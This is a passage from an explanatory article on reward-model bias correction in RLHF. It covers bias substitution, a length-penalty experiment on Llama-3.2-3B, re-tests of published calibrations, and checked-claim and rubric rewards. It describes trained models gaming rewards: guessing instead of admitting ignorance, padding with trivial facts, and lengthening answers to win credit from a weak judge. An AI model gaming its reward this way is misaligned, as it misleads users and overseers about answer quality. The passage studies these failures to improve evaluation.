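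In an example adapted from their proof, a reward model gives equal weight to length, confidence and correctness, but only correctness has real value. The three features are unrelated in the checking data, but in the language model's own answers length may be related to the other two, in which case training for length changes them too. For instance, if the language model's long answers tend to be cautious, rewarding length holds confidence down, and removing that reward lets confidence rise.

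The table shows how removing the length reward affects four language models that differ only in these correlations. Changes are in standard deviations, and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, is set to 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
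| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Worse answers and more confidence |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the checking data are the same in all four cases, so any score computed from them is also the same. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that an evaluator cannot tell from any score on the checking data alone whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another feature or gone too far, even when the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in that data. They use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases like the third row, in which another surface feature changes and quality does not improve.

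The proof shows that a correction can fail unnoticed, not that it usually does. Scores on fixed data can still help predict the result of training. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models that used other reward models as a proxy for true quality. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.75 with success at selecting the best of several answers, and at 0.61 with success after PPO.

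The proof also assumes that the checking data do not come from the language model about to be trained. If the data do come from that model, a developer can in principle reweight them to estimate what training will produce. The estimate is unreliable if training favours answers that the original model rarely gave.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test whether bias substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO and a recent Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward per 100 tokens of answer length, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

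They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. The model also stated how likely each of its TriviaQA answers was to be right. The last row of the table gives the probability that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is chance).

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
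|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the largest penalty, the model wrote shorter answers and gave many more wrong ones on TriviaQA, while its stated confidence rose slightly. Its MMLU accuracy held up, which is evidence against a general loss of ability. Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed near their starting levels, so the penalty rather than RLHF itself caused the change.

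Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedging, because hedges add length and reward models already tend to prefer confident wording. They did not test whether the reward for the trained model's answers depended more on how confident the wording was. The rise in confidence was also small compared with the fall in accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the penalty did harm than that the reward came to depend on confidence instead of length.

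The size of the harm is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 were at or near the limit of statistical significance. Sycophancy showed no clear trend. The experiment covers one language model, one reward model and one set of training requests.

The effect of a length penalty on accuracy can vary by model and task. In the RLHF experiment by Li and colleagues, a fixed penalty left TriviaQA accuracy well above the baseline for one model (47.2% against 32.6%) and about equal to it for the other (48.3% against 48.5%). But the same penalty lowered the first model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 83.9% to 76.0%. A developer who tested only one of these abilities could easily misjudge the penalty's effect.

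### Published corrections under a second test

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested post-hoc reward calibration, the fitted curve that reversed FsfairX's bias on RM-Bench. They had each of five reward models select the best of 64 answers to every request. When they pooled the answers to all AlpacaEval requests, the calibration appeared to work, reducing the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037.

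However, a reward model selects among answers to the same request, and among those the average strength of the correlation between reward and length rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For the smallest Skywork model, the correlation went from +0.088 to −0.228, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones.

The correction had small and mixed effects on the selected answers. Length-controlled win rates against the answers selected without it ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%. On GSM8K, the accuracy of one reward model's selections fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

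A linear correction by Fein and colleagues worked better. It compares the internal representations of long and short answers to the same request, then removes the direction that separates them. On AlpacaEval, this brought the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same request closer to zero for all five reward models. Win rates were between 51.5% and 54.4% for four models and 46.2% for the fifth.

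Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the re-tests. Twelve reported better answers but did not track enough other features to rule out such a shift. The remaining thirteen, including those by Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers. Many of these methods may work well, but the published evidence is not enough to show it.

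### Testing a correction on the answers it produces

Developers can test a correction to a reward model by comparing the answers that result from the original and corrected rewards. Lamparth and colleagues recommend briefly training a language model with each reward, or using each reward model to select the best of many answers. The developer then measures correctness and at least length, confidence and sycophancy in both sets of answers. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend using at least two starting models from different families, because the same reward model can affect different language models differently.

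They also want developers to report how much the rewards vary before and after the correction. A correction that shrinks all differences between rewards by the same factor leaves every ranking unchanged but has the same effect as a larger β, so a change in the trained model may not come from removing a bias.

If quality falls, the developer can try applying only part of the correction, such as a quarter or a half. If quality improves at one of these settings, the full correction was too large. If no setting helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

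Liu, Miao and colleagues came fairly close to this procedure. They trained two language models with both versions of a reward and measured quality, verbosity and sycophancy. Measuring stated confidence and factual accuracy as well would have been useful, given what happened with the length penalty.

The procedure works only for the features on the developer's list. A correction may leave confidence and sycophancy unchanged but make the model refuse more requests or use more emojis. Averages can also hide a change, for instance if half the answers become much longer and the other half much shorter.

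The hardest part is measuring correctness. TriviaQA questions have known answers, but most requests do not, and a developer who relies on an AI judge may miss a bias that the judge shares with the reward model.

### Rewarding checked claims and verifiable answers

Developers can also base the reward on something that style does not affect. They can reward a model when its program passes the tests, its maths answer matches the known solution or a proof checker accepts its proof. For longer text, they can use software to check individual claims, as FActScore and SAFE do, and base the reward on the results.

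Such rewards leave out everything the check does not cover. If only the final answer is scored, as in the control run by Wen and colleagues, a confusing or false explanation does not lower the reward.

A reward for correct answers can also encourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and gets 0 by admitting that it doesn't know. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, guessing averages −0.6 points, so admitting ignorance, which still earns 0, becomes the better choice.

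Padding and omissions can inflate rewards for checked claims, just as they can inflate the scores those rewards use. If each supported claim adds a point and each unsupported one subtracts a point, the answer about the Alder Bridge, which has four supported claims and two unsupported ones, earns 2. Removing the two errors raises this to 4, but keeping them and adding four trivial facts raises it to 6. These rewards also don't measure whether the explanation is clear or whether the most important fact comes first.

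A developer can reward completeness with a *rubric*, a list of points that an answer should satisfy, but this may again push the model toward longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which things the answer had to include made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and the answers grew longer during training. A weak AI judge decided which points each answer satisfied. Stronger judges rejected 39% of the newly credited points at first and 65% by the end. Judges without the rubric rated the trained model better than its starting version on completeness, but worse on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. These ratings come from a single training run.

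Separate rewards for different qualities can also conflict. In another experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the developers used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Giving relevance more weight made the answers shorter and lowered their factuality and completeness scores. A developer who combines a reward for checked facts with one for readable prose would likewise have to decide how much weight to give each.
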